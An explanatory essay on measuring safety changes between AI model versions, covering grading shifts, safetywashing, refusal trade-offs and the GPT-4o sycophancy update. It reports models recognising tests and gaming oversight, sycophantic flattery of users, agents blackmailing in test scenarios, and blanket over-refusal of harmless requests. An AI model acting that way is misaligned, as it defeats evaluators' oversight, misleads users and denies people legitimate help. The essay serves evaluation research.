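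OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes two safeguards. OpenAI compared simulated answers from the new model with simulated answers from the old one, so that any distortion common to both would cancel. It also compared GPT-5.5's simulated answers with its actual answers to users, and found that the rates of disallowed content typically differed by a factor of 1.2. Both checks are sensible, but the first would not remove a distortion that affects one version more than the other, like the one OpenAI suspected in April.

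Some judges give longer answers higher scores. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, a longer answer has more chances to meet the grading criteria. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of wordiness to estimate this effect, and now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

| Model | Original score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
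|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5 before the adjustment and 6.8 points lower after it. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 2.8 points behind GPT-5.5 to slightly ahead. The adjustment may overcorrect when the extra text is useful, so it is worth publishing both scores, as OpenAI does.

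The size of an improvement can also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, so it has more chances to get one wrong.

Changes in grading are another reason not to compare scores from different system cards. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hate in April, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.2% in August, an apparent gain of 11 points. In the same August table, the faster "Instant" version of GPT-5.5 scored 100%. OpenAI had merged the hate and harassment tests in July, and it warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time. The apparent gain could come from any of these changes or from the difference between the two versions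 of GPT-5.5.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability: GPT-4 in 2023

In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a widely shared study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), seemed to confirm it. The study compared the March and June versions. In the revised study, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a drop of about 17 standard errors.

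The study originally used only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". On a test made up entirely of primes, this change in the default answer looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should expect such changes. A model acquires its abilities in its initial training, which is too expensive to repeat, but developers regularly fine-tune its behaviour afterwards.

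The revised study included composite numbers and still found a drop of 33 points. Its apparent conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor probably comes from the numbers each tested. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version probably recognised easy composites, such as even numbers, and guessed that the hard ones were prime.

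The June version had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its answers averaged four characters, compared with 638 in March. When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank by about three-quarters. As with Kaplan's models, the difference between versions depended heavily on whether they reasoned before answering. Neither side reports a prompt that made the June version reason, so we can't tell whether it had lost the ability or the test had failed to elicit it.

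The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the share instead rose between versions, from 52% to 70%. That gain could be chance, since there were only 50 problems, but the original decline did not show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Chen and colleagues still count the formatting as a fault, which is reasonable because they had asked for code only. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes can break software built on the model.

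The same study reports an apparent safety improvement. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and only five in June, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. But its response rate on 1,506 questions from public opinion polls also fell, from 97.6% to 22.1%. The June version was much less likely to answer questions in general, so its lower score on sensitive questions is weak evidence that it had become better at recognising harmful ones. Zou told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether these models were getting better or worse.

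Outside evaluators also need to know which model they are testing. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so an evaluator might attribute such a change to chance or to their own test. One remedy is to store a model's answers and compare new answers with them. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this with 500 items and 16 model services, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models.

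### Safety scores that rise with general capability

A new model version that is more capable overall will often score higher on safety tests too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this is. The title refers to presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They put the models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on a common scale, then found the weighted sum that varied most between models (the first principal component). This score captured 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared each model's capability rank with its rank on a safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

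| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinion | −67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −88 |

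Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. TruthfulQA therefore followed general capability more closely than a typical capability test did, although developers often reported it as a measure of honesty. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests they examined were closely correlated with capability. The weaker correlations are imprecise, because with 26 models a correlation between about −39% and 39% could be due to chance.

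The way a test is scored can create the link. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and one common measure of it is the Brier score. But

Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement term,

and the refinement term shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across chat models, compared with 20.1% for the calibration error alone. A developer who reports the calibration error avoids most of the problem.

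Adjusting for capability works much like alpha, which gives a fund no credit for returns that a passive portfolio would have earned. Ren and colleagues report correlations and do not calculate adjusted scores, but the natural next step is

adjusted change = change in safety score − *b* × change in capability score,

where *b* is the typical rise in the safety score for each point of capability. OpenAI's correction for the length of health answers has the same form. Suppose a new version gains 5 points on a truthfulness test, with a standard error of 1 point, and 5 points on capability. If *b* is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2, we would expect a gain of 4 ± 1 points from capability alone. The adjusted gain is 1 point with a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or 1.4. A gain of five standard errors has become one that chance could easily produce.

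The estimate of *b* can be misleading because newer models tend to have both more capability and more safety training. A comparison across released models will therefore count some of the effect of safety training as an effect of capability. A developer can avoid this by training the same base model with and without the new safety method. Ren and colleagues support such comparisons but doubt that a convention of making them would last. They argue that when a test becomes popular, developers come under pressure to raise the score in the easiest way, which is to make the model more capable.

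### Can capability itself make a model safer?

Users benefit from a more truthful model whatever made it truthful, and the comparison with funds does not hold here. An index fund provides market returns cheaply, so an investor should not pay a manager for them, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction has no equivalent way to get the benefit of a more capable model. Adjusting for capability is therefore appropriate when judging whether a safety method worked, but not when judging whether users will see fewer false answers.

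Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability can improve properties such as truthfulness, but they argue that it also increases the harm a malicious user could do, as the correlation of −88% for weapons knowledge suggests, so overall risk may not fall. They add that if a problem will disappear as models become more capable, safety researchers should work on something else. This advice about research priorities doesn't bear on whether the new version is safer.

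Recent studies find that the answer depends on the kind of safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer over many steps, supports the objection. Models that followed instructions better generally acted more safely, especially the proprietary ones. But those models had probably also had more safety training, and the comparison excluded attempts in which the agent failed to carry out the task.

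*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, found that the more capable model in each of two families was little or no better at avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. Comparing models within a family is closer to comparing versions of one model than Ren and colleagues' comparison across developers is, although these are only a few pairs.

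The closest replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI agents. In models from 2024 and 2025, a score for scientific and general knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. The score's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but shrank to −0.16 when the study grew to 40. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. Capability clearly predicted how well the agents did their work, but it did not consistently predict either kind of safety.

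These correlations are themselves noisy. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two safety tests across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A developer with only a few versions therefore can't estimate *b* reliably from its own models.

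Capability can also make a model look less safe. AgentHarm, one of the tests in the study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safer than one that succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on scientific questions, had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, which may partly reflect failed attempts. A new version of a model could refuse harmful tasks as often as the old one and still score worse because it is better at completing them. Counting refusals separately from failed attempts would show whether the model's refusal rate or its ability had changed.

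### Refusing more of everything

The easiest way to raise a refusal score is to refuse more requests of every kind. Suppose a model estimates how dangerous each request is and refuses those above some limit. If the estimates for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of the same width, the distance between the curves is

Φ⁻¹(share of harmful requests refused) + Φ⁻¹(share of harmless requests answered),

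where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. This distance measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart:

| Version | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| New, stricter | 95 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| New, more discerning | 95 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

Both new versions halve the failures on harmful requests, and either improvement would be highly significant in a large enough test. But the stricter version is no better at recognising harm and turns away twice as many legitimate users, which shows up only in the results on harmless requests.

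Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared models on eight safety tests. Scores on two tests of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89. Both were negatively correlated with scores on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Truthfulness was nearly unrelated to how strictly models refused requests.

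This is also a reason not to combine safety scores into one number. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor explained 79.4% of the variation in leading models' scores on capability tests. For the eight safety tests, one factor explained only 47%, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three to describe the results well. An average that includes several similar tests of harmful requests will reward strictness several times. How to weigh strictness against helpfulness is a value judgement that statistics can't settle.

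Some scoring rules reward a model that makes no distinction at all. In R-Judge, another of the tests in Wang and colleagues' study, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

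2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 models scored lower than if they had given the same constant answer for every record, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the constant answer only 0.5.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of progress than either alone, because improving one can worsen the other.

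On a set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and it says it therefore expected those models to score lower. If the cyber prompts had the same origin, they exaggerate the 32.5-point gap, as the choice of conversations may have exaggerated the early gains in the April table. A fairer test would use new attacks developed against each model. Astra also did better in a separate OpenAI test with attackers that adapt to the model's replies, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

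### Models that recognise a test

A safety score is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and developers have growing evidence that models do not always do so. Some models reason, before they answer, about how an evaluator will grade or monitor them. OpenAI calls this metagaming, and calls it "oversight gaming" when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. OpenAI published examples of both from GPT-6 Astra, and warns that the absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

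More items cannot correct for this. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test, and 85% when it does not. The old version recognises 60% of the items as a test and the new one recognises 90%. Their scores will be

0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 85 = 93.4% and 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 85 = 97.6%.

The gain of 4.2 points is more than four standard errors with 1,000 items per version, and about 14 with 10,000. But both versions refuse 85% of harmful requests from real users, and the newer one is only better at recognizing when it is being tested.

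An evaluator can look for suspicious patterns in the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing in which

chance of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's general level of safety on the test, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. A model that passes hard items and fails easy ones has an improbable pattern of results, even if its total score looks normal. To test the idea, researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the models were this cautious only on certain items, the check caught at least 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models.

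The first check caught only 35% of cases in which the model was more cautious on every item, because that pattern resembles a safer model's. A second check, which compared the model with its own earlier results, caught 84% of those cases. The second check is of little use for comparing versions, because a new version is supposed to differ from the old one. The models in this experiment were following instructions, and a model trained to evade the check might be harder to catch.

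Making the test harder to recognise is more promising. Because OpenAI's simulations start from real conversations, they contain few of the usual signs of a test. For coding agents, OpenAI had to simulate some of the tools. To check the realism, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. It was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. A more capable model might detect clues that GPT-5.4 missed, so developers would need to repeat this check with each new model.

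### The GPT-4o update: a real change that the tests missed

A model can also score well after a real change for the worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

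The test results before the release had generally looked good. OpenAI had checked abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as the model's personality and its safety against malicious users. It had also run an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

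A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also relied partly on those ratings. People sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them, so sycophancy could have raised the score. Several other changes in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them individually, but may have contributed to the problem in combination.

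OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the measurements look good. This gives testers' impressions more weight than a significance test would, which seems right when they notice something that no existing test measures. Their impressions can be wrong, so the natural response is to turn them into a new test and run it on both versions before the release.
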